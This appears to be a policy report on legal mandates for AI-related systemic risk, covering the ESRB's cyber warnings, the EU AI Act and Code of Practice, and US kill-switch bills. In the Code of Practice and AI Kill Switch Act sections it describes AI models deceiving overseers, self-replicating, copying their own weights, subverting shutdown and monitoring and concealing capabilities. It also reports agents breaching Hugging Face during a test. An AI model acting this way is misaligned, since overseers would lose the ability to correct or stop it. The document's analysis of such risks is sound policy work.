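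Cecchetti and colleagues looked at the whole system and concluded that existing tools are "likely sufficient", with some changes. They suggest adjusting capital and liquidity requirements for faster withdrawals, revising the central bank's emergency lending and strengthening circuit breakers. They based this view on developments up to autumn 2025, and said that later advances might require an entirely new approach. They also identified a gap that these changes can't close, since EU macroprudential authorities have no power over AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. A central bank can make a bank hold more cash because its customers use similar agents, but it can't require the developer to disclose how many depositors use the same model or to release an update in stages.

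### Finance only, or the wider economy

A mandate that covers economic shocks has to specify which ones, because some of the shocks that worry financial authorities come from investment in AI and have little to do with what agents do. In the Federal Reserve's survey for its November 2026 stability report, 87% of contacts cited AI as a salient risk. They pointed to cyber attacks, complicated financing, and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would bring down share prices, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Barr expected the seven largest AI companies to have more than $800 billion of debt by the end of the year, Infobae reported. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, also warned of a disorderly market correction. A law against "economic shocks caused by AI" would make a supervisor of agents responsible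 for a stock market bust caused by AI investment, even if every agent worked perfectly.

Job losses are a harder case. Barr's *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy* (February 2026) discusses three scenarios: a gradual rise in productivity that the labour market could absorb, rapid adoption that disrupts employment, and an AI bust. He thought the economy was closest to the first, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed's Barr outlines AI risks to finance, labor market*. *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September he said AI had not yet materially affected the labour market but that governments and businesses should prepare. American unemployment was 4.3% in April 2026, little changed since the previous summer, according to a Federal Reserve governor's speech published by the BIS. A national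 average can miss losses in particular occupations, but so far it shows no general shock.

Supporters of a finance-only mandate can argue that the necessary institutions already exist. Financial authorities have statutory objectives, supervised firms and emergency tools, and after 2010 they wrote new rules quickly. For wider shocks, central banks respond to falling demand, and the Federal Reserve has a legal duty to promote employment. When an employer replaces staff with agents that do the work well, nothing has malfunctioned. A supervisor told to prevent the resulting job losses would have to decide whose work deserves protection and how much customers should pay for it. Mersch's argument that elected politicians should make such distributive choices is stronger here than it was for mortgage limits.

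The argument for a wider mandate starts with how shocks spread. Each firm that cuts its wage bill acts sensibly, but workers are also customers, so if many firms do it at once they may all sell less. Suppose a million people earning £30,000 lose their jobs in one year. They lose £30 billion in pay, and benefits replace a third of it. If they would have spent 80% of the remaining £20 billion, shops and landlords lose £16 billion. Higher profits and lower prices would offset some of that, but the owners who gain may spend less of each extra pound than the workers did. If the same job losses were spread over ten years, many people would find other work in that time. Some of those who stayed unemployed would default on their loans, so a shock that began outside finance would still reach the banks. Cecchetti and colleagues also describe a more sudden route, in which an AI system that runs a power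 grid or telecoms network fails, paralysing payments and causing a financial crisis.

Officials respond to these shocks using data that arrive late. Unemployment figures rise only after people have lost their jobs, and interest rate cuts usually take a year or more to have their full effect. Developers and vendors may know months earlier which tasks firms are handing over to agents. A supervisor could collect that information but would have few ways to act on it.

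| Wider shock | Who can already respond | What a supervisor of agents could add |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid job losses | Governments, through benefits and retraining | Early figures on which tasks firms are giving to agents |
| Falling demand | Central banks and finance ministries, through interest rates, taxes and spending | Scenarios for their forecasts |
| A bust in AI investment | Financial stability authorities | Very little, since the risk lies in debts and share prices |
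| Many purchasing agents cancelling orders at once | Usually nobody with the power to act in time | Limits on automatic cancellations, or an order to pause them |

The supervisor could go further and slow the spread of agents into particular jobs, for example by limiting how many call-centre workers a firm may replace each year. This could buy time for retraining, but it would keep prices higher for customers and might send the work to countries without the limit. Its benefits would also be hard to prove, because nobody can observe the job losses it prevented. A legislature that wants the supervisor to have this power should grant it explicitly. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* describes the remit of the White House's Super Intelligence Force as planning for "SI-enabled threats", which leaves unclear whether mass unemployment is such a threat.

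The last row of the table suggests a better boundary for the mandate than the financial sector. When purchasing agents cancel orders together, the harm comes from how they react to the same signal, and a supervisor with authority over them could stop it. A law could therefore cover sudden shocks caused by the combined actions of agents in any industry. It could leave employers' decisions to replace staff to elected governments, with the supervisor required only to report what it learns about them. Inside finance, existing authorities could keep the lead, provided the supervisor can obtain information from model developers and pass it on to those authorities.

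## The European Systemic Risk Board and system-wide cyber attacks

A security cascade spreads damage through software and trust rather than prices. The closest precedent for a stability mandate against such cascades is the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU created in 2010 mainly to address risks in credit and markets. The board began working on cyber attacks in 2017, and in June 2026 it adopted a formal warning about AI models that can carry them out.

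### A definition that leaves out the cause

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the economy of the EU or a member state, and for the working of the single market. The disruption must occur in finance and be one that could harm the wider economy, but it can have any cause, such as a property bubble, a fraud or a broken payment network. The definition avoids the circularity of the British one, but it does not specify how serious the consequences must be.

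The President of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs the board, and most of its voting members are governors of national central banks. The board holds at least four ordinary meetings a year. It collects information from other authorities and can issue warnings and recommendations.

A recommendation sets a deadline, and its addressee must tell the European Parliament, the Council (the member states' ministers), the Commission and the board what it has done, or justify doing nothing. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council, but it can't impose a fine or issue an order. This duty to act or explain does not apply to warnings, which an addressee may legally ignore.

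The Regulation's list of addressees for both kinds of document includes the EU itself, member states, financial supervisors and the authorities that wind up failing banks. All the addressees are public bodies, so the board would have to reach a bank or an AI developer through one of them.

### How cyber attacks came within the mandate

The Regulation's articles have never mentioned cyber attacks. The board set up its European Systemic Cyber Group in 2017, under the original wording. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2019/2176* (2019) revised the definition of systemic risk slightly, mainly to cover harm to a single member state. A new recital in the preamble described the board as discussing stability risks "regardless of their origin" and monitoring vulnerabilities that result from technological change.

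Legislators thus supported the broad reading the board had already adopted, but did not write it into the mandate. Recitals help to interpret EU law but cannot override its articles. Article 3 still ties the board's mission to systemic risks "that arise from developments within the financial system", which is narrower than the recital.

The board then had to show that a cyber attack could meet the definition. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) acknowledged that no cyber attack had yet done so in finance, and it set out four stages by which one might. The first is the context, which covers the attacker, the weakness and the way in. The second is the shock, the immediate technical and business damage. The third is amplification, in which the damage spreads through operations, finances and confidence. The fourth is a systemic event, in which the system can no longer absorb the disruption.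 The decisive step comes when an operational problem leads to losses of money or confidence.

In one of the board's scenarios, which involves no attacker, a large bank updates the software that processes its payments overnight, and the update corrupts the payment data. Technicians re-enter the payments by hand but miss the cut-off for updating balances, so the backlog grows. Cards and cash machines stop working. Other banks can't settle payments with the affected bank, and false reports of a sophisticated attack circulate online. Foreign investors, unable to tell the country's banks apart, charge all of them more for funding. Customers of healthy banks start to withdraw their money.

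The board regarded the loss or alteration of records of value as the most dangerous kind of shock. A bank that loses its account balances and their backups no longer knows what it owes each depositor, whereas a website outage leaves those records intact. The board called preparedness the cyber equivalent of capital buffers and suggested studying "data vaulting", which means keeping protected copies of essential records.

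The confidence channel is the weakest part of this account. The same report describes a Visa failure in 2018 that affected 5.2 million card transactions over about eight hours, and a European bank that halted all its operations for up to 48 hours to repair its records. It does not say that either led to a run. The board's scenario is plausible because the disruption lasts longer and leaves balances in doubt, but nobody has seen the whole sequence happen.

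### From coordination to a system-wide limit

The board took its first formal step on cyber risk in December 2021, when it recommended that the three European Supervisory Authorities work with the ECB, the board and national authorities on a joint response to major cross-border cyber incidents. This led to the pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework, through which financial authorities share information and coordinate. Because its members are financial authorities, the framework doesn't give them any control over the software companies they may need during an attack.

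The second idea was a limit for the whole system. The 2020 report had described an "impact tolerance threshold", the point beyond which the financial system could not absorb a disruption. In 2023 the board encouraged authorities to develop systemic impact tolerance objectives, which would define how much disruption to a vital function the system can bear. They resemble the impact tolerances that British banks set for themselves but apply to the combined effect of many disruptions.

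Suppose ten banks each handle a tenth of a country's payments, spread evenly between 9 am and the 6 pm cut-off for same-day settlement. Each bank has a four-hour tolerance for disruption. The authorities decide that the economy can cope if up to 15% of a day's payments miss the cut-off. An attack then disables several banks from 3 pm until 6 pm.

| Banks disabled for three hours | Share of the day's payments that miss the cut-off | Within each bank's own tolerance? | Within the system's tolerance? |
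|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 13.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 16.7% | Yes | No |

The objective covers the third case and also gives the supervisor a reason to act before an attack, for example by asking whether five of the ten banks rely on the same software. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the 15% with little experience to base it on.

### The warning of June 2026

The board adopted its warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), on 25 June 2026 and published it on 7 July. The board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The warning covers advanced general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". The board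 wrote that these models could find weaknesses in software, build working tools to exploit them and carry out full-scale attacks by themselves.

The ESRB published test results in a note accompanying the warning, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), which draws on work by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute tests models on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the latest models completed every step within the same budget.

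This is good evidence of rapid progress, but a simulation can't show how often an attack would succeed against a bank whose staff are looking for intruders. The board conceded that data on real-world use were limited. It used "fully automated" to mean that people could build a model into a process that needed no human intervention, not that the model planned and ran the whole attack alone.

The argument that AI capabilities create systemic risk begins with how quickly attackers can exploit software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually gives the software's maker up to 90 days to release a patch before telling the public. Attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and the board believes that AI models can now do it in minutes or hours. A patch can also help attackers, because a model can compare the old and new code to identify what the maker fixed.

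Suppose a bank needs 14 days to test and install each patch. If attackers need 21 days to build an exploit, the bank finishes a week early, but if they need only one day, it is exposed for 13 days. In the second case, with one critical patch a week, the bank would have about two known flaws open to attack on an average day, and more if AI models find flaws faster. It could skip the testing but would risk breaking its own systems. The note cites the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024, which cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

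The European Systemic Risk Board calls independent attacks on many institutions "systematic" and attacks that together impair the financial system "systemic". Systematic attacks could become systemic in two ways. Banks use the same or similar software, so one flaw can expose many of them. Repeated disruptions could also persuade the public that banks in general are unsafe.

The note illustrates the boundary with a hypothetical case in which criminals use AI models against smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. One bank fails, several cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic damage, and some of those firms go bankrupt. The board does not class this as systemic because the wider system keeps working. The note gives no number of failures that would make it systemic.

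The board is less clear about how long the danger will last. It expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run and describes the next few years as a transition. Yet it warns that simultaneous attacks could bring a "permanent increase in systemic cyber risk". A drafter would need to know which is right to decide whether the mandate's powers should be temporary.

### Who has to respond

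The warning is "of a general nature" and names no addressee. The board asks all its members to consider how the new models affect banks' resilience, and wants supervisors to ensure that payment and settlement systems are protected. It also says that an effective response must involve AI providers, software companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source code. Neither these groups nor the supervisors have to reply, because the board issued a warning rather than a recommendation.

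Financial authorities still responded quickly. Regulation Tomorrow reported that the European Supervisory Authorities backed the warning and were working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of financial firms. The ECB told the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks to submit plans for dealing with AI-related cyber threats by 31 October 2026. It will compare the plans to find common weaknesses. It also postponed its yearly IT questionnaire from September to February 2027.

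The ECB's letter is the most concrete step linked to the warning, but the warning probably didn't cause it. The text the board adopted in June already cites the ECB's request as an example of current work, and the ECB's president chairs the board. The letter has force because the ECB directly supervises the banks it wrote to. The board contributed by saying publicly that the problem concerned the whole system, which may matter more for supervisors who had not yet acted.

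Two months later, Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warned in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August that the most advanced AI models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he urged firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines.

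According to Seers (2026), Bailey also told the ministers that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI models, and called on governments to support safe release and deployment as a priority. The FSB would only consider what it could do "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026). This division of labour is sensible because the danger comes from outside the FSB's field and governments can legislate on AI.

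### A sensible reading, with a blurred edge

Mission creep occurs when a body extends its work to aims the legislature did not clearly give it. The European Systemic Risk Board has a good defence on the central question of whether cyber attacks fall within its mandate. Its definition of systemic risk covers disruption in finance, whatever the cause. Banks can't make payments or keep accounts without computers, so cyber attacks are one of the likelier ways for payments to stop.

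The best counter-argument is that Article 3 covers developments within the financial system, and an AI company releasing a model in California is not one. The board can reply that the banks' dependence on shared software is such a development, and that the model only makes that dependence more dangerous. This reply works for patching, payment systems and supervision.

The argument is less convincing for some of the board's other demands. The warning calls for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models, and the press release calls on the EU to increase its "strategic autonomy" in this area. The concern is reasonable, since most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the note reports that Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing US export controls. Banks that can't use the best models to find their own weaknesses are at a disadvantage.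 But a policy on access to foreign AI also involves trade, defence and industrial strategy, on which central bankers have no special authority. The note seems to recognise this, since it describes questions of digital autonomy as beyond its scope.

Stretching the board's mandate in this way is fairly harmless because, as with the Bank of England's open objective, the powers attached to it are limited. Governments can reject the board's opinion. If a law let a supervisor block the release of a model or cut off a supplier, each new interpretation of its mandate would add to what the supervisor could forbid.

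### Harm that never reaches a bank

An open definition of the cause does not help when the harm falls outside finance. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locks computers and demands payment, infected about 230,000 machines in more than 150 countries. Britain's National Health Service lost access to computers and MRI scanners, and car makers halted production. The ESRB applied its four-stage model and concluded that "the financial sector was not affected, so financial stability was not at risk". That conclusion was correct under the ESRB's mandate, which does not cover harm such as cancelled scans.

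The NotPetya attack a month later came closer. It brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in less than a minute and disrupted Maersk, which handled between 15% and 20% of world shipping. Maersk recovered its data because one server happened to be offline. The board thought a permanent loss could have had systemic repercussions for the global economy. Under its Regulation, however, such a loss would count as a systemic risk only if it also disrupted the financial system.

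AI agents could also cause a cascade that falls outside the EU's definition of systemic risk. Suppose a coding agent installs a malicious package from a software registry, a public library of reusable code. The package steals the agent's passwords and uses them to publish malicious versions of other packages, which agents at hospitals and public offices then install. Operations are cancelled, benefit payments go to the wrong people, and thieves copy patient records, with no way to get the copies back. The definition does not apply because the hospitals' banks are still working normally.

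Waiting for the harm to reach finance is a poor strategy even for protecting banks. Suppose one in 50 of the registry's users is a financial firm, and the number of infected organisations starts at one and doubles every hour. After six hours, 64 organisations are infected, probably including only one or two financial firms. If supervisors need another six hours to learn of the attack and agree on a response, the total reaches about 4,100, including some 80 financial firms. A supervisor watching the registry could have acted while the compromise was still small.

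Financial supervisors may not know which firms depend on the registry. The ESRB note warns that DORA's registers of technology contracts may miss open-source components and suppliers further down the chain, and that some firms are exempt from keeping these registers. For attacks outside finance, EU bodies such as the cybersecurity agency and a network of national incident response teams can share warnings and help victims. Their work centres on securing individual organisations and responding to incidents, whereas a macroprudential supervisor would also limit how much essential work depends on one component.

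The board's account of attackers would also need updating. Its 2020 report lists states, criminals, terrorists, activists and insiders, each with a motive. The 2026 warning mostly describes AI as a tool that such people use, and mentions agents inside banks mainly as hard for managers to track. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A law that required proof of a malicious attacker might not cover that case, while the European definition would cover it if the disruption reached the financial system.

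A legislature could therefore keep the European approach to causes and change the system it protects, from finance to a named list of shared services and essential users, such as software registries, hospitals and public offices. It would also have to let the supervisor deal directly with the people who run those services. A registry's maintainers can remove a doctored package in minutes, but the European board can't even send them a warning. A duty to explain inaction would suit slow problems, such as too many hospitals relying on one component. For a compromise that doubles every hour, the supervisor would need the power to order a package removed, with a quick right of appeal in case it picks the wrong one.

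## The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk

The European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk to the financial system, whatever the cause. The definition in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) of 2024 covers harm to almost anything, up to society as a whole, but only if the harm comes from the capabilities of the most advanced AI models. A legislature writing a stability mandate for AI agents might be inclined to copy the AI Act's definition because it is already in force and was written for AI.

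### The definition, phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Article 3* lists the definition, Article 3(65), with the Act's other definitions. It builds on Article 3(2), which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Developers therefore have to consider the likelihood of harm, which the American council declined to estimate for MetLife.

A systemic risk under the Act must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build it into many products. Its capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release, although people could lose control of a model at that stage too.

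The word "specific" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings. If "risk" means a broad category such as cyber attacks, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can help attackers too. If a risk need only come from something that advanced models can do, such as writing text, almost everything qualifies. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open wording, but they conclude that the Act supports an intermediate reading, in which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in the others.

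Under this reading, a risk can drop out of the definition even as the danger to the public grows. Suppose an older model gives criminals a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €10 billion of damage, and a new model gives them a 1 in 100 chance. The expected damage rises from €10 million to €100 million a year, so the risk is specific to the new model. If somebody then publishes a method for getting the same help from the older model, the public is in more danger, but the risk is no longer specific to advanced models and the definition no longer covers it. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its systemic status because newer models overtake it, even though it is just as widely used and just as dangerous.

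The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Hacker and colleagues argue that "market" should include the rights and laws that shape European commerce, since a purely economic reading would leave out harms such as discrimination, but they admit that the wording doesn't settle the matter. An economic shock would easily meet this condition, but a loss of control would meet it only through its consequences.

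Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the supply chain from developer to user. The faulty update that makes a shared model swap days and months would spread this way, but the definition excludes it because any model could make that mistake and the risk must be specific to advanced ones. A compromise that passes between agents on unrelated models may depend on advanced capabilities, but it fits the propagation condition poorly because it spreads between users rather than down the chain from one developer.

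### How a model qualifies

Under Article 51, a model carries extra duties if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent "capabilities or an impact", on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would pass that threshold in less than 12 days.

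The consultancy EY (2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities. Hacker and colleagues likewise think that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, because a model might have near-perfect safeguards.

*Recital 111* of the Act provides that the threshold should change with technology and be supplemented by capability benchmarks. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's code of practice warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

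### The duties and the incidents

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including through adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and can enforce them only from August 2027 for models already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

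Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The test is about outcomes, so a near miss doesn't count. The word "irreversible" probably excludes most outages, even a day-long power cut, unless they also cause one of the other harms. Losing control of a system isn't on the list either, so a developer would have nothing to report under this definition if an agent ignored its operator for six hours but harmed nobody.

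### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on what developers must look for, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Signing helps a company show compliance, but the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it.

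The safety chapter, which the same non-profit organisation reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess.

| Specified risk | How the Code describes it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to build |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
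| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do |

Of the four harms that a stability mandate for agents might cover, security cascades and loss of control have a close match here, but outages and economic shocks do not. However, when developers look for further systemic risks, they must draw on a longer list of examples that includes risks to critical infrastructure and economic security.

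The Code's description of loss of control sets no minimum duration or harm, so a temporary failure to stop a model might count. The Code also lists possible origins, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. But the description concerns control over "a model", so it wouldn't obviously apply if operators could each stop their own agents and nobody could stop the pattern the agents produced together. American bills define loss of control differently.

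The Code also partly fills the gap in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) out of secure storage, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. These reports would help investigators, but they would come too late to contain a compromise that doubles in size every hour.

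### Developers set their own limits

The Code leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, at least one of which its model has not yet reached. It then explains how it will use those levels to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

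Suppose two developers test whether their models can copy themselves to an outside server, and both models succeed in 30% of attempts. The first developer has set its limit at 20% and has to stop. The second has set its limit at 50%, with a margin of 10 percentage points, and can release its model. Both have followed their own rules. The AI Office receives each developer's reasons and can challenge them, but the Code sets no common limit for it to apply.

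There is a good argument for letting developers set their own risk thresholds. In 2025 nobody knew which test results should count as dangerous, and a number written into the Code might have been obsolete within months. British banks also choose their own impact tolerances, but a bank that sets its tolerance too loosely mostly harms its own customers, while a developer that underestimates the risk of losing control of its AI could harm people everywhere.

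### A microprudential rule with a systemic name

The Act's definition of systemic risk depends on what a single model can do, and the Act places duties on that model's developer. This is close to microprudential supervision, because the Act sets no limit for the system as a whole. Hacker and colleagues cite two studies that also place the Act's concept of risk at the level of the individual firm or sector.

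Suppose 20 models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and each developer judges that acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is about 2% a year. A macroprudential supervisor would decide whether society should accept that 2% risk, then work back to a limit for each developer. Under the Code, each developer considers the overall risk from its own model, but no step in the acceptance test adds up the risks from all the models. The AI Office could add them up, because it receives every signatory's report.

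The Code lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems, or to fail to coordinate with them, as a possible source of systemic risk. Its example safeguards include ways to identify agents, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents among agents. A developer can therefore cover agent ecosystems in its assessment, but it sees only its own part of them.

### Does the Digital Services Act do it better?

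Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act defines systemic risk wrongly. Decades of finance research traced such risk to the connections between institutions, but the Act bases it on the properties of single models. This leaves out failures that arise between agents and harms from older models that millions of people still use. Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

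The DSA applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their owners must assess four kinds of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to health, minors and well-being. This duty doesn't depend on how advanced a platform's technology is or whether the harm affects a market.

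Hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact, show how the AI Act and the DSA differ. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. Because newer models tend to make fewer such errors, the problem is hard to call specific to the most advanced ones, so the AI Act may not treat it as systemic. Advanced models may be more convincing when they are wrong, which could bring some hallucinations back within the Act, but Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road". Under the DSA, by contrast, a large search engine that adds AI answers must consider whether false ones could mislead voters.

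The DSA accounts for harm that comes from scale better than the AI Act does, but it isn't a ready model for agent ecosystems. It lists systemic risks without defining them, and critics quoted by Hacker and colleagues say this lets political pressure and negotiation with platforms determine what the term means. It also wouldn't reliably cover agents, because software that orders stock or releases payments may never use a large platform. A rule based on user numbers would also have to specify whether to count the agents or the people behind them.

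The best defence of the AI Act is that rules about models are practical. Such a rule places duties on a particular company, which can check in advance whether the rule applies by counting the operations used in training. No one owns an interaction between thousands of agents, so a duty to prevent it might not bind anyone in practice, even if it applied to everyone in theory.

Hacker and colleagues agree that a legislature may limit duties by computing power, capability or company size, whether to provide a clear rule, to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement. They object that the Act builds this limit into its definition of systemic risk, which implies that other models can't cause it. The distinction is sound, since a law could give its supervisor a broad objective and still impose detailed duties only on the largest developers. The supervisor could then look for dangers outside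 that group and ask for new powers if it found any.

### A thousand agents below the threshold

To see why the difference matters, suppose 300 European healthcare groups use 1,000 AI agents to order a sterile fluid for surgery. The agents come from 40 vendors and run on five models from five developers, all trained with well below 10²⁵ operations and well behind the most advanced models. The supplier has enough stock for every agent to buy two weeks' worth. After a false report that a factory has closed, each agent orders three weeks' supply instead of one, which is still within its spending limit. The first 667 or so agents get nearly all the stock, and the other 333 get almost nothing. Hospitals cancel operations, and some patients suffer serious harm.

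| Provision | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Scope (Article 2) | Yes. It covers developers and vendors that supply the EU, wherever they are based |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Yes, but it concerns each model and not how the agents interact |
| Computing-power presumption (Article 51) | No. All five models are below it |
| Designation by the Commission (Article 51) | Possible, but only model by model |
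| Duties for systemic risk (Article 55) | No, unless the Commission designates a model |
| Definition of a serious incident (Article 3(49)) | Probably met, because patients suffered serious harm |
| Duty to report the incident | Probably not |

The last two rows show a gap. The shortage may well be a serious incident, since the definition includes indirect harm, though lawyers could argue over which of the 1,000 systems caused it. But the Act requires reports from developers of models with systemic risk and from providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for listed sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. Ordering supplies isn't on that list. Even if it were, the amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

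The Commission's power to designate is the most promising route. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows a model to be classed as a systemic risk for its reach in the EU market instead of its high capabilities. An annex to the Act presumes such reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The 300 healthcare groups fall far short of that number, but a model might reach it through its other customers. Its developer would then have to assess systemic risks, but could still argue that panic buying is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Designating one of the five models would also not cover the agents running on the other four.

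If one of the five models were above the threshold, its developer would have to assess its systemic risks, and the Code would prompt the developer to consider interactions with other systems. But if the agents were spread evenly across the five models, that developer's model would run only 200 of them. Restraining those 200 would reduce the total order from 3,000 weekly supplies to 2,600, still above the 2,000 in stock.

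Official guidance on the Act has so far concentrated on models. The guidelines that the Commission links to Article 51 cover the scope of developers' duties, and Hacker and colleagues report that these guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific or unique to the most advanced models. Guidance on agents could clarify who should report a joint failure, but it could not remove the word "specific" from the definition.

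A legislature could keep the Act's practical advantage by regulating a different company. In the example, the supplier sees every order, knows its own stock and could limit each buyer to one week's supply. It doesn't develop AI, so the Act's duties for systemic risk would never apply to it. A law could instead require businesses that take large volumes of orders from agents to set such limits and report sudden surges, with a threshold based on the share of orders that agents place.

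## Loss of human control in US bills and state laws

The EU's Code of Practice describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The most detailed American description is based on what the model is trying to do. It appears in a July 2026 bill that would let the federal government order an AI system to stop. A rival bill and a Californian law already in force mention loss of control without defining it. Another bill, from September, would try to prevent it by banning the systems most likely to cause it.

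### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

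To be covered by the bill, an AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. A covered company must offer such a system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered systems and companies by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

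Companies inside the perimeter would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The term covers four kinds of event, provided that they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
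- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples. The system may act against instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise "high-stakes". It may change its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

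Unintended conduct is the only kind that must cause a set amount of harm before it counts as a covered incident. If a faulty update makes a model swap days and months, the agents that use it still pursue their owners' goals, so the fault is covered only after it causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A model that accesses its own weights without permission is covered at once, even if it harms nobody. This difference is defensible because ordinary faults are common and other laws deal with them, while a model that evades supervision is a warning sign even if no harm follows.

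The damage doesn't have to come from a single event, so regulators could arguably add up small losses. If one model's error cost 20,000 customers $5,000 each, the total would reach the $100 million threshold. But the bill applies the threshold to each system separately. If agents on five developers' models joined the same panic and each model's agents caused $30 million of damage, none of the five models would meet the threshold, even though the damage would total $150 million.

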